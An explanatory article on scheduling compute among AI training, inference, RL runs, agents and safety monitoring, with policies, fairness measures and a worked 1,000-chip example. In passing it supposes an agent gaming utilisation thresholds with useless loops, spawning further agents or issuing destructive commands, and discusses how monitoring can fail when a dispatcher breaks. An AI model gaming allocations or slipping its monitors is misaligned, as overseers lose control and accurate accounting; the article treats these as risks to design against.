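# Dividing Computing Power Among AI Workloads: Scheduling, Throttling and Preemption Under Safety Constraints

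## What is being divided, and the ways to limit a job

AI developers, and the cloud operators that rent machines to them, run many different jobs on a shared pool of chips. A company may be training a new model while it serves customers with an older one, tests a third for dangerous behaviour, and runs agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. There is rarely enough capacity for every job, so software called a scheduler controls which jobs run, on which chips, and when.

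Schedulers predate modern AI and have mostly served speed, low cost and fairness between users. AI adds safety constraints, which are rules meant to limit harm regardless of the effect on speed or revenue. An operator might forbid an agent to run unless chips are available for the software that checks what the agent does. To enforce that rule, a person or program must be able to slow or stop the agent, so the operator has to decide how to take chips back as well as who gets them.

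### Compute and the jobs that consume it

Compute means processing capacity. In AI, nearly all of it comes from accelerators, which are chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The most common are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed for drawing images. Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, appear often in price reports.

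People measure compute in several units. The number of chips describes capacity at one moment. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by time, so 500 chips for two hours is 1,000 chip-hours. Engineers who compare large training runs count arithmetic operations. Companies that sell access to a finished model count tokens, which are small pieces of text. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of a word.

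Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by repeating a short cycle. Each cycle feeds the model some data, calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and makes those changes. Nobody is waiting for the result of any one cycle, so a training job can stop between cycles and resume later if the operator has saved a checkpoint, a copy of the job's state. Many training jobs cannot continue on fewer chips, because the chips share the work and have to combine results in every cycle, and the usual software expects a fixed number of them. The operator must therefore supply all the chips at once or none, which is called gang scheduling. *Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Datacenters* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with elastic training, where a job adapts to however many chips are free. The location of the chips also matters,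 because a job spread over distant machines loses time to communication.

The survey draws on six months of records from 2020 at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, covering over 6,000 GPUs and 1.5 million jobs. Most jobs ended quickly, while a few ran for weeks or months. Large jobs made up a tenth of the total but used over half of the compute. Those proportions are old, but the imbalance still matters to anyone who needs to free capacity quickly, since a small number of jobs may be using most of it.

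Inference runs a model to produce output, such as an answer or a piece of code, and somebody is usually waiting for it. Gao and colleagues describe responses due in under a second, and in some services in under a tenth of a second; a response that misses its deadline may have no commercial value. Requests arrive in bursts that operators cannot predict, so they keep spare chips for busy periods, and those chips are mostly idle the rest of the time. But inference is easy to divide because each request is small and separate. An operator who loses a tenth of the chips serves people more slowly or turns some away, whereas a gang-scheduled job stops if it loses one chip and has no spare to replace it.

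That account of inference predates the chatbot boom and doesn't describe agents well. An agent session is a series of inference calls, but it can run for days with no customer waiting for a response. Scogo, an Indian company that makes agents for IT support, runs some of them around the clock to monitor its clients' systems. Its co-founder told Mint that the company had not accounted for this compute in its earlier contracts and might lose money on them.

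A reinforcement learning (RL) run needs capacity for both inference and training. The model generates attempts at tasks, a scoring program grades them, and a training step updates the model according to the scores. If the operator takes away the chips that generate attempts, the chips that update the model soon sit idle. The run can stop cleanly after an update, but stopping before the next update is complete loses any unfinished attempts unless the operator has saved them. When the tasks involve software tools, the model also acts during the run, unlike in ordinary training. This matters for safety because a fault can have effects outside the model's own parameters.

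Safety work also varies in whether it can be delayed. An evaluation, which tests a model, can often wait until the evening, but monitoring has to read the output of other jobs while they run.

### Scarcity in 2026

Compute was scarce for most of 2026. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws largely on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how providers rationed their customers' usage in the spring. In March the coding tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas. Later that month Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, changed its session limits and temporarily offered double usage at off-peak hours to shift some load away from peak hours. On 10 April GitHub announced new limits on Copilot, its coding assistant. OpenAI decided to close its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business tools. Traffic through OpenAI's API had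 risen from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute over the preceding six months or so.

Rental prices also rose. An hour on a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 in April, up from $2.75 two months earlier. By October, an H100 on a one-year contract cost 60% more per hour than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, another Wall Street Journal story, published in Hindustan Times. Cloud providers had also begun to require multi-year contracts, often with up to 30% paid in advance.

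The same story describes fights over allocation inside Google, which owns its data centres and planned up to $200 billion of capital spending for the year. Noam Shazeer, a researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Unnamed insiders told the Journal that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes bypasses the formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important, and that Demis Hassabis, who ran the company's AI laboratory until August, was frustrated at how little went to long-term research. Google may see the matter differently, but if the insiders are right, a share of compute reserved for safety work through the same formal process could be overridden in the same way.

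By the end of the year, it was less clear how severe the shortage was. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A Taiwanese summary of that reporting, NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, cites an executive who said some multi-year rental prices had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks. It also cites a market index in which the price of on-demand B200 rental fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. Another Taiwanese article, 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？*, reports that some AI companies were reselling capacity they had over-ordered, but that index providers still found rental prices fairly stable in early December. It suggests that the problem may be distribution more than demand.

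In the short run, a company has a fixed number of chips, so when all of them are busy, some users have to go without. Cheaper rental would help the company plan next year's capacity, but it does much less to relieve a shortage today. Spare chips in another company's building are of little use to a job whose chips must sit close together, and few companies will sign a three-year lease to cover a shortage that lasts an afternoon.

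### Six ways to limit a job

In everyday speech, "they cut the agent off" could mean that an operator rejected its next request, slowed it down, froze it or ended it. These actions leave the world in quite different states. In the table, the principal is the person, team or company that a job runs for and that pays for what the job uses.

| Lever | What the operator does | What keeps running | Is it reversible? |
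|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse admission | Turns a job away before it starts | Everything already running, including the same principal's earlier jobs | Yes. The job can start later, and only time is lost |
| Cap a total | Sets the most compute a job may consume, over its life or over a period | The job, at full speed, until it reaches the cap | Yes, by raising the cap. The compute already spent is gone |
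| Throttle | Lowers the rate at which a job consumes compute | The job, more slowly | Yes, almost at once |
| Pause | Halts a job and keeps its state | Nothing of the job itself | Yes, at the cost of a delay |
| Preempt | Takes chips from a running job, whatever its principal would prefer, usually for another job | The job that receives the chips; the losing job too, if it is elastic and keeps some | Only as far as the last checkpoint |
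| Terminate | Ends a job with no intention of resuming it | Nothing of the job itself, though other jobs that it launched may carry on | No. At best a new job can start from an old checkpoint |

Caps and throttles are the easiest limits to confuse. A job that uses 100 chips for ten hours consumes 1,000 chip-hours. If it is throttled to 50 chips, it consumes the same total over twenty hours. A cap of 1,000 chip-hours would still let it use them all in one hour on 1,000 chips. A throttle therefore gives a human supervisor more time to notice that something is wrong, while a cap limits the total but not the speed. Windsurf's daily quotas act as a cap within each day and limit the average rate over a month.

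A cap also doesn't specify what happens when a job reaches it. GitHub Copilot users who hit the new limits had to wait or switch to another model, so in practice the cap meant that further requests were refused. For a training run, the operator would have to choose between pausing and terminating it, ideally beforehand.

The unit of the cap matters as well. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported at the end of November that GPU rental prices had risen over the year while token prices had fallen. A dollar cap set in January and left unchanged would by then have allowed more tokens for an agent that buys its compute by the token, but fewer chip-hours for a job that rents chips.

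Throttling suits some jobs better than others. An operator can slow customer inference by assigning it fewer chips or accepting fewer requests per minute. Removing chips from a gang-scheduled run halts it, so the operator can slow it only by making all the chips work more slowly.

A job can be both paused and preempted, because "paused" means that it has halted with its state intact, while "preempted" means that its chips were taken away. A preempted job with a recent checkpoint is in effect paused, but one with no checkpoint has to start again. Gao and colleagues put the overhead of pausing and resuming at seconds to minutes, depending mostly on the size of the job, though their survey predates today's largest runs. A five-minute overhead would add about 0.01% to a month-long run but 50% to a ten-minute job, which might hardly advance if the scheduler interrupted it repeatedly.

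A paused job can either keep its chips or give them up. If it keeps them, it can resume quickly, but other jobs can't use them in the meantime. If it gives them up, a gang-scheduled job may wait a long time to resume, because it needs all its chips to be free at once. For some work, pausing a job has much the same effect as ending it. A customer whose question is paused for ten minutes has probably gone elsewhere, even if the system could still answer it.

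All of this concerns whether the job can continue. None of the six levers undoes what it has already done. This hardly matters for an ordinary training run, because it produces parameters on the operator's own disks. It matters more for an agent, because the operator can pause it in a second, but pausing doesn't retract any emails it has already sent.

### A cluster of 1,000 chips

This example uses an invented cluster of 1,000 identical chips, all equally well connected, with no two jobs sharing a chip. Real clusters mix generations of hardware, and some machines are closer together than others. Four claimants compete for the chips.

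Customer inference needs 400 chips during the day, when people are at work, and 250 at night. An RL run needs 512 at once and cannot run on fewer. Safety evaluation and monitoring need 100 at all hours. The last workload is a research agent with the open-ended task of looking for better ways to train models. It could use any number of chips, because there is always another experiment to run.

| Claimant | Chips by day | Chips by night |
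|---|---|---|
| Customer inference | 400 | 250 |
| RL run | 512 or none | 512 or none |
| Safety evaluation and monitoring | 100 | 100 |
| Total without the research agent | 1,012 | 862 |
| Research agent | any number | any number |

At night the first three fit, with 138 chips to spare. By day their requests total 1,012 chips, 12 more than the cluster has, even without the research agent.

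## Scheduling policies and how a safety rule changes them

The invented cluster cannot meet everyone's demand during the day, so its scheduler needs a rule, called a scheduling policy, for deciding which jobs wait. A policy "starves" a job if it can leave the job waiting indefinitely while others run.

### Queues, ranks and borrowed chips

The simplest policy is first come, first served. The scheduler starts the job that has waited longest once enough chips are free, and until then every job behind it waits too. The policy needs no information about the jobs, and every job gets its turn as long as the ones ahead of it finish. The research agent never finishes, so if it arrived first and took all 1,000 chips, no other job would run.

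Even among jobs that do finish, short ones wait a long time relative to their runtime. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded a week of activity on a university cluster with 219 GPUs that used this policy. Short exploratory jobs, with a median runtime of under 30 minutes, made up 62% of submissions and used 11% of the GPU-hours. They waited a median of 47 minutes to start. On average, the GPUs used only about 20% of their computing capacity, partly because each research group had a fixed monthly quota and could not use another group's idle GPUs.

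Under strict priority, the scheduler gives the top class of jobs everything it needs, then moves down the ranking. When a higher class needs more, the scheduler takes chips from the bottom. This gives the top class the best service but starves the bottom class whenever the others can fill the cluster. Borg, the cluster manager that Google described in 2015, worked partly this way, evicting less important tasks to make room for production work.

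ModelLess, a system for serving language models at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, sorts requests into three tiers (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026). "Online" requests have a user waiting and come first. "Job" requests come next and include the attempts that a model generates during an RL run. "Flex" requests sit in a queue with no deadline. When an online service has received no requests for a set time, such as a minute, the system moves that service's model from the GPUs into ordinary memory and lends the GPUs to a lower tier. The next online request evicts the lower-tier work. A large model takes about 3 to 4 seconds to return to the GPUs, compared with more than four minutes to start from scratch.

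Shi and colleagues replayed a week of real traffic to services that held 1,100 GPUs and found that about 38% of the GPU-time could have gone to lower tiers. The figure fell below 8% when returning a GPU to the top tier took four minutes. They call the 38% an upper bound because the replay assumed a borrower with unlimited work and ignored most limits on where a job can run. In a four-hour test of the system on one eight-GPU machine, all 375 of the borrower's requests finished despite 41 evictions. However, lending out idle GPUs also slowed the top tier, and about 12% of online requests waited more than two seconds for their first token.

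Quotas with borrowing are meant to guarantee a fixed share of GPUs without leaving that share idle. In DeepShare, each tenant, meaning a user or team, has a GPU quota and labels its jobs guaranteed or best-effort. Guaranteed jobs count against the quota. Best-effort jobs use spare GPUs, by default up to twice the tenant's quota, and may lose them when guaranteed jobs need them.

The scheduler scores how well it is serving each tenant by dividing the number of GPUs that the tenant's guaranteed jobs hold by its quota or its current guaranteed demand, whichever is smaller. A tenant with a quota of 100 that needs 80 and holds 40 has a score of 0.5. Using the smaller number means that a tenant gains no priority by requesting more than its quota, and doesn't look underserved when it has little to run. The scheduler smooths the scores over time and serves the tenant with the lowest score first.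 It considers job length only when two tenants have the same score.

In a replay of 3,200 jobs from the institution's cluster, fixed quotas with first-come, first-served scheduling gave every tenant its full entitlement, but the average job waited about 27 hours. DeepShare also delivered the full entitlement on average, with a wait of under 20 minutes. In a physical test with 50 jobs on 16 GPUs, DeepShare's average completion time was 34% lower than under fixed quotas, and tenants received at least 95% of their entitlement in 93% of checks. The exceptions occurred mostly when tenants together demanded more than the cluster had, or just after a preemption. These jobs are small by the standards of an AI laboratory, since 77% of those in the physical test used a single GPU.

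### Short jobs, turns and bids

Shortest remaining time first runs whichever job is closest to finishing, and interrupts it if a shorter one arrives. This lowers the average time to completion. If a one-hour job and a ten-hour job need the same chips, running the long one first finishes them after 10 and 11 hours, an average of 10.5. Running the short one first finishes them after 1 and 11 hours, an average of 6. But if short jobs keep arriving, the long job may never run.

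The scheduler also needs an estimate of how long each job will take. *Prediction-Assisted Online Distributed Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Clusters* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicts this from past jobs, since nearly 65% of the jobs in its source data recurred at least five times in two months. Its scheduler doesn't interrupt running jobs, which avoids the overhead of pausing them. It simulates a single machine that can interrupt jobs freely, and starts jobs on the real cluster in the order they finish in the simulation.

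This policy was tested on three sets of 75 jobs, using two H100s divided into 14 virtual GPUs. Total completion time was up to 44% lower than under five other policies, and 7% higher than with perfect predictions. In a simulation with 2,000 GPUs and up to 150,000 jobs, the reduction ranged from 31% to 91%.

This scheduler predicts a length of zero for jobs it has not handled before and sends them to the front of the queue. That is reasonable on a research cluster where most new jobs are quick trials, but an agent that keeps submitting new short experiments could stay ahead of a long training run indefinitely. DeepShare limits this problem by comparing how well tenants are served before it considers predicted length. Wang and colleagues also replayed Tiresias, an older scheduler that favours jobs that have used the least GPU-time so far. On public records, it cut the average wait from 52,546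 seconds under first come, first served to 2,900 seconds, but in the replay with the institution's quotas, it gave tenants on average only 15% of their entitlement.

Time slicing gives each job a short turn on the chips. Gandiva introduced it for GPU training in 2018, and it is useful to researchers who want early results from many trials and will abandon most of them. Jobs start soon but take longer to finish, and time slicing doesn't suit a customer who needs an answer immediately and can't wait for the next turn. A user may also get ten turns by splitting one job into ten, unless the scheduler counts turns by principal.

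Later systems used other methods to keep jobs from waiting for a whole machine. Singularity, from 2022, could change the number of chips a job had without changes to the user's code. *Scheduling Deep Learning Jobs in Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters via Wise Resource Sharing* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduler that lets two jobs share a GPU, which cut average completion time by 27 to 33% compared with schedulers that interrupt jobs. Some pairs of jobs slowed each other severely, so the scheduler has to choose carefully which jobs to pair.

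An auction lets users state how much an earlier place in the queue is worth to them. Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Auctions*, designed one for requests to a language model. Each user bids to move a request from the back of the queue to the front, and pays for the loss their bid causes other users. If one user bids $6 and another bids $4, the first goes ahead and pays $4, the amount the second lost by going last. Under this payment rule, users do best in any single auction by bidding what the place is worth to them. The auction maximises total value as measured in bids, so it starves users with little money as readily as users with unimportant work.

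Google divides several hundred thousand training chips among its teams through an internal market, according to *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026). Senior administrators give each business unit a weight, the units give their teams credits, and software bids the credits on each team's behalf. Prices change about once a minute so that demand matches the supply of chips. Teams have no guaranteed quota in this market. The company can take back chips at short notice, for example when customer traffic surges, and the price of the remaining chips then rises.

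### Allocation as an optimisation

An operator can also write the choice as a mathematical problem. Let xᵢ be the number of chips that job i receives, vᵢ(xᵢ) the value it produces with them, and wᵢ a weight for how much the operator cares about that value. With C chips in total, the problem is:

maximise w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + …  
subject to x₁ + x₂ + … ≤ C

Under strict priority, the weights are so far apart that no amount of lower-ranked work makes up for one chip of higher-ranked work. In an auction, bids replace the weighted values. Luo, Liu and colleagues formulate a related problem, minimising the sum of completion times, with further constraints on when jobs may start and how many GPUs each server has.

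Large versions of these problems take too long to solve exactly, so schedulers use approximate methods. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) describes a scheduler that uses a trained model to rank jobs and an optimisation program to assign hardware to them. It reports queueing delays up to 81% lower than those of earlier schedulers.

Suppose that during the day each chip in the 1,000-chip cluster produces 10 points of value an hour with customers, 8 with safety work, 6 with the RL run and 1 with the research agent, and that all the weights are 1. The best allocation gives the RL run its 512 chips, customers their 400, safety the remaining 88 and the agent none, for a total of 7,776 points an hour. Starting the RL run is worth far more than the value lost by taking 12 chips from either safety or customers, and safety loses them because they are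 worth slightly less there.

### Four ways to add a safety rule

The operator could protect safety work by giving it a larger weight. With a weight of 1.5, each safety chip counts as 12 points, more than the 10 for each customer chip. Customers now lose the 12 chips and safety work keeps its 100.

On a busy day, customers could use 488 chips, each worth 20 points. The best allocation then gives 488 chips to customers, 512 to the RL run and none to safety, even though safety's weight hasn't changed. A weight above 2.5 would have kept chips for safety that day, but for any fixed weight, other work can become valuable enough to displace it.

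In a market like Google's, a team can also lose computing power without losing any credits. Administrators can create credits for one team without taking any from another, which Sivan and colleagues count as an advantage. But the number of chips stays the same, so a safety team with the same credits as before can buy fewer of them.

A low weight also fails to restrain a job when no other job needs the chips. If the agent has a weight of 0.01 and 500 chips are free, the formula still gives it all 500, because even a little value is better than leaving them idle. The operator can prevent this with a ceiling, a constraint that limits the agent to 64 chips however many are free.

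A floor requires the scheduler to give safety work at least 100 chips, however valuable the other jobs are. On the ordinary day, the floor lowers the total by 0.3%, from 7,776 points to 7,752. On the busy day, counting safety at its unweighted 8 points, it lowers the total by about 9%, from 12,832 to 11,632.

Economists call the gain from relaxing a constraint by one unit its shadow price. Here, the shadow price of a chip reserved for safety is 2 points on the ordinary day and 12 on the busy one. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) applies a similar price to capacity kept for interactive users, which a provider could otherwise sell to customers willing to wait. No job can override the safety floor, however valuable the job is, but a sufficiently senior person can remove the floor. Managers are most likely to want it removed when commercial pressure is greatest, which is also when keeping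 it sacrifices the most value.

The floors together must also fit within the cluster's capacity. If customers have a floor of 400, safety 100 and the RL run 512, the total is 1,012, which is more than the cluster can provide. When guaranteed demand exceeds capacity in DeepShare, the scheduler gives priority to the worst-served tenants, and in one simulation a tenant's score fell to 0.72. ModelLess is stricter with its most protected online services. It checks capacity when an operator creates one, and admits only as many as could all be active at once.

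That check is an admission condition, the last of the four forms. The operator lets a job run only if a stated requirement holds. For the research agent, the requirement might be that monitoring software is running, or that the agent's developers have submitted a safety case, a structured argument that the job is safe to run. A condition can also limit the job's size, for example by allowing the agent up to ten chips for every chip that monitors it. Unlike a floor, this rule lets the operator run no monitoring when the agent isn't running.

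The rule also has to hold when the scheduler fails. ModelLess is partly fail-closed, meaning that some failures stop the work they affect. If a model fails to pause properly, it accepts no more requests until the system has restored or rebuilt it. But if the central dispatcher fails, active models keep running and nobody can evict a borrower. If a monitor's chips had been lent to an agent, the monitor could not get them back. Shi and colleagues checked the ordering of these safeguards by reading through it and did not inject faults. An operator would therefore need to test such a case before relying on the safeguards, and even then it seems unwise to lend monitoring chips.

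There are few measurements of how much value schedulers lose under constraints, and none concerns safety rules of this kind. The closest come from schedulers with other requirements. Harris and colleagues let bids reorder requests only in ways that preserve the server's cache, which stores work on the shared beginnings of prompts. This keeps about 80% of the value of an unrestricted order. But the unrestricted order raised average delay by as much as 12 times, and their measure of value is based on a request's place in the queue rather than its actual wait. The constraint may therefore reduce the value to users by much less than a fifth, or even benefit them.

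DeepShare's test is more worrying because an operator watching only utilisation would have missed the harm to tenants. When Wang and colleagues removed the score that protects tenants, the share of checks that met the guarantee fell from about 92% to 66%, but GPU utilisation stayed about the same or rose slightly.

*Position* (2025), a paper about training neural networks, argues for constraints when a requirement is non-negotiable. It also accepts that weights are easier to work with and suit preferences with no clear threshold. The same division seems right for scheduling. An operator who wants more safety research but has no particular amount in mind can use a weight, while one who believes that an unmonitored agent must not run needs a constraint.

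### The 1,000 chips by day and night

Strict priority is a common policy. The operator ranks customers first, then safety work, the RL run and the agent. During the day, customers use 400 chips and safety work uses 100, leaving 500. The RL run needs 512, so it cannot start, and the agent gets all 500 though it is ranked last.

At night, customers need only 250 chips. The agent gives back 362 and keeps 138, so the RL run can have its 512. In the morning, customers need another 150. Taking all 138 of the agent's chips would still leave them 12 short, so the scheduler halts the RL run and the agent expands to 500 again. If day and night each last twelve hours, the agent gets 7,656 chip-hours a day and the RL run gets 6,144. The agent ranks below the RL run but receives more compute because it can use any number of chips.

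The operator might respond with a ceiling of 64 chips on the agent:

| Claimant | Priority only, day | Priority only, night | Ceiling of 64, day | Ceiling of 64, night |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer inference | 400 | 250 | 400 | 250 |
| Safety evaluation and monitoring | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RL run | 0 | 512 | 0 | 512 |
| Research agent | 500 | 138 | 64 | 64 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 436 | 74 |

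During the day, 436 chips are now idle. Renting that many Blackwell chips at the April price of $4.08 an hour each would cost about $1,780 an hour. In the points used earlier, the loss is small, at 436 an hour out of 5,300, because the agent wasn't producing much with each chip.

In return, the agent's mistakes develop more slowly and are smaller. A supervisor who checks the agent after eight hours has 512 chip-hours of work to review instead of 4,000. The nightly handover is also simpler because the RL run can start on idle chips, so the operator doesn't have to interrupt the agent or risk the interruption failing.

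Whether this is worth $1,780 an hour depends on how the agent could do harm. A ceiling helps a great deal if the danger is that the agent runs thousands of experiments that nobody has time to understand. But 64 chips are more than enough to issue one destructive command, so if that is the danger, the money would be better spent restricting what the agent can access.

A rule that ties the agent's share to monitoring could leave fewer chips idle than a fixed ceiling. Suppose that 30 of the 100 safety chips monitor the agent, and the rule allows ten agent chips for each of them. The agent can then use 300 chips. If the operator moves 19 idle chips to monitoring, the agent can use 481, and the whole cluster is busy. This is better than a fixed ceiling only if the monitoring works and one monitoring chip is enough for every ten agent chips. An operator with no evidence for either should probably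 accept the idle chips, at least until it has tested the monitor.

The laboratory should also look for another use for the chips. A ceiling on one job leaves them idle only if nobody else can use them, and laboratories usually have evaluations or small training jobs in the queue. The laboratory could also sell the time to outside customers who don't mind waiting. It then loses only the difference in value between what the agent would have produced and what the replacement produces, which could be very small.

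If the RL run could shrink from 512 chips to 500, it would lose a little over 2% of its capacity and could run all day. No chips would be idle, and the ceiling would not reduce output by day because no chips would be left for the agent. Assuming that the run's value falls in proportion to its chips, the cluster would produce 7,800 points an hour, 2,500 more than under strict priority alone. That gain is nearly six times the output lost to the ceiling, so most of the waste in this example comes from the run's need for all 512 chips.

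ModelLess shows how such a run might work. Each job declares a minimum and a maximum number of copies of the model for generating attempts. The system never preempts the minimum, but it can reclaim copies above it and continue their unfinished requests on the remaining copies. If each copy occupies eight chips, the RL run would have to give up two copies to free 12 chips, leaving 496 chips for the run and four for the agent. Only the part of the run that generates attempts shrinks; the part that updates the model keeps its chips. Shi and colleagues have built this tier but have not yet tested it end to end, so the saving has been calculated but not measured.

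## Fairness between users, jobs and agents

Every policy described so far leaves somebody waiting, and an operator who has to justify the wait to them needs a definition of fairness. Computer scientists have taken several definitions from economics, all of which start from a fixed list of claimants. That list is easy to draw up for researchers on a university cluster, but much harder for agents that can start other agents.

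### Equal shares, and four tests for them

Under max-min fairness, the scheduler makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. With a single resource, this means equal shares, except that anyone who wants less gets less and the others divide the remainder. If three users share a cluster and one wants only 20% of it, the other two get 40% each. An operator can weight the users, so that one with a weight of 2 gets twice as much as one with a weight of 1.

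Jobs usually need several resources, and in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min fairness to this case. A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest fraction of, and that fraction is their dominant share. Dominant resource fairness, or DRF, applies max-min fairness to the dominant shares.

In the slides for their talk *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues divide a machine with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory between two users. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is a larger share of the memory than of the processors, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is processors. DRF gives A 3 processors and 12 GB, enough for three tasks, and gives B 6 processors and 2 GB, enough for two. Each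 user then holds two-thirds of their dominant resource.

Economists have standard tests for an allocation like this one:

| Test | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incentive | With n claimants, each does at least as well as with a private 1/n of everything | Half the machine would run 2.25 tasks for A and 1.5 for B. Sharing runs 3 and 2 |
| Envy-freeness | No claimant would do better with another's allocation | With B's allocation, A could run half a task. With A's, B could run one |
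| Strategy-proofness | No claimant gains by misstating its needs | If A claimed to need 6 GB per task, it would get only 2.25 processors and run 2.25 tasks |
| Pareto efficiency | Nobody can get more unless somebody else gets less | All 9 processors are busy, so an extra task for A would take a processor from B |

DRF passes all four, assuming that resources can be divided into arbitrarily small amounts. A market in which A and B started with equal budgets and traded freely would do less well. It would leave nothing idle, but B could raise its share of the processors from 55% to 60% by claiming to need 2 GB per task instead of 1.

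Users sometimes cheat to get more computing power. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy for a set share of the time, such as 80%. To raise that figure, some users ran loops that did no useful work. An agent that writes its own job requests might discover the same trick on its own.

No policy that has a sharing incentive and is Pareto efficient can also guarantee that nobody loses when the operator adds more of a resource. If the operator buys more memory, for example, someone's allocation may shrink.

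Equal shares also work badly on the invented 1,000-chip cluster. By day, safety work needs only 100 chips and the other three claimants get 300 each, which is too few for the RL run to start. At night, customers use 250, and the RL run and the research agent get 325 each. That is still too few, so the run never starts, whereas under strict priority it ran at night. If the scheduler reallocates the run's unused share, the agent ends up with 500 chips by day and 650 at night.

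### Fairness over a whole job

The operator could instead judge how well it treated a job by when the job finishes. Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues (2019), in *THEMIS*, proposed a measure called finish-time fairness:

ρ = T_sh / T_id

Here T_sh is the time the job takes in the shared cluster, including any waiting, and T_id is the time it would take on a private cluster with 1/N of the chips, where N is the number of competing applications. A ρ of 1 or less means the job has a sharing incentive. A ρ of 2 means the job took twice as long as it would have on its private share.

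In a worked example, an application with 10,000 GPU-seconds of work competes with three others for 16 GPUs. It would need 625 seconds on all 16, so with four applications sharing them, T_id is four times that, or 2,500 seconds. On two GPUs the application takes 5,000 seconds, twice T_id, so ρ is 2. On four GPUs it takes 2,500 seconds and ρ is 1.

The same arithmetic works for the RL run, even though the run could never start on a private quarter of the 1,000 chips. If the run would take ten days with the cluster to itself, T_id is 40 days, and the scheduler meets the standard by giving it 512 chips for a quarter of the time. But the research agent never finishes, so it has no ρ.

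Mahajan and colleagues had two further reasons to abandon equal shares for training. In records from a large internet company, the median task ran for 3.75 hours, so a new job could wait a long time if the scheduler reassigned GPUs only when a task ended. Some models also slowed down much more than others when their GPUs were spread across machines. Suppose two jobs training such models each need four GPUs, and the cluster has two machines with four GPUs each. Giving each job two GPUs on each machine satisfies DRF, but both jobs would run faster if each had its own machine.

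The Themis scheduler lends out GPUs on ten-minute leases. When leases expire, it offers the GPUs to the 20% of applications with the worst ρ. These applications bid by reporting what their ρ would be with different sets of GPUs, and the auction's payment rule is meant to make honest bidding the best strategy. In a simulation, an application that exaggerated its need for closely placed GPUs gained nothing.

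Mahajan and colleagues tested Themis on 64 GPUs with job records from Microsoft. They compared the highest ρ, that of the worst-treated application, under Themis and four earlier schedulers. Themis did 1.75 times better than Optimus, which favours jobs that are close to finishing, 2.2 times better than Gandiva, 2.25 times better than Tiresias and 3.25 times better than SLAQ. The paper's introduction claims an improvement of at least 2.25 times, but the results against Optimus and Gandiva are below that. Themis improved fairness without wasting GPU time. On the workload with larger jobs, it used slightly less than Gandiva, which packs jobs together for efficiency.

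One pair of jobs shows where the gain came from. A short job of about 83 minutes had a ρ of 1.9 under Tiresias and 1.2 under Themis, while a long job's ρ rose from about 0.9 to about 1. The long job lost little because an hour's delay is a small fraction of a long run. At a ρ of 1.2, the short job would still have finished sooner with its own share of the hardware.

### Counting tokens

Language model services have a different problem, since thousands of clients send them small jobs of unpredictable length. Many providers limit each client to a number of requests per minute. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a limit turns clients away even when the machines have room. The limit also treats a request of 2,000 tokens the same as one of 200.

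The Virtual Token Counter (VTC) scheduler keeps a running total of the tokens processed for each client. Output tokens count more than input tokens because the model can process input tokens in parallel but has to generate output tokens one at a time. When there is room for another request, the scheduler takes one from the waiting client with the lowest total. It updates the totals as the model produces each token, so it doesn't need to know in advance how long an answer will be.

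VTC raises a client's counter when the client rejoins the queue. Otherwise, a client that had sent no requests for a week would return with a very low counter and could hold up everyone else until it caught up. Sheng and colleagues prove that the difference in service between two clients that both have requests waiting stays within a fixed bound, which is at most twice the best possible. VTC achieves this without leaving capacity idle.

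Some tokens take more resources to process than others, however. *Equinox* (2025) argues that no single measure can be fair to both users and operators, and keeps one counter for the tokens and delay users experience and another for hardware use. It reports 13% higher fairness than VTC, but on its own measure.

Agents that have been working for a while send the model a long history with every call, which slows down other requests in the same batch. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran requests with 16,000 tokens of history alongside others with 176,000. Compared with running alone, those with the shorter history were slowed 19% to 24% more than those with the longer one.

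An agent's owner cares more about the finished task than about any single model call. Suppose two agents each need 100 seconds of a whole GPU. If they share it equally, both finish after 200 seconds. If one runs first, it finishes after 100 seconds and the other still finishes after 200, so neither is worse off. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduler based on this idea. It works out the order in which agents would finish under equal sharing, then serves them in that order and lets each use as much of the machine as it can.

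In a test with two document-merging agents on one GPU, the average completion time fell from 210 to 166 seconds, and neither agent finished later than before. Across a wider mix of agents, the average was 57.5% lower than under VTC. About 8% of agents finished later, by less than 10% on average. The method depends on predicting each agent's total resource use. Yang and colleagues do this with a small model for each type of agent, trained on 100 earlier runs. That suits an agent that summarises documents all day, but an agent doing open-ended research may have no comparable history.

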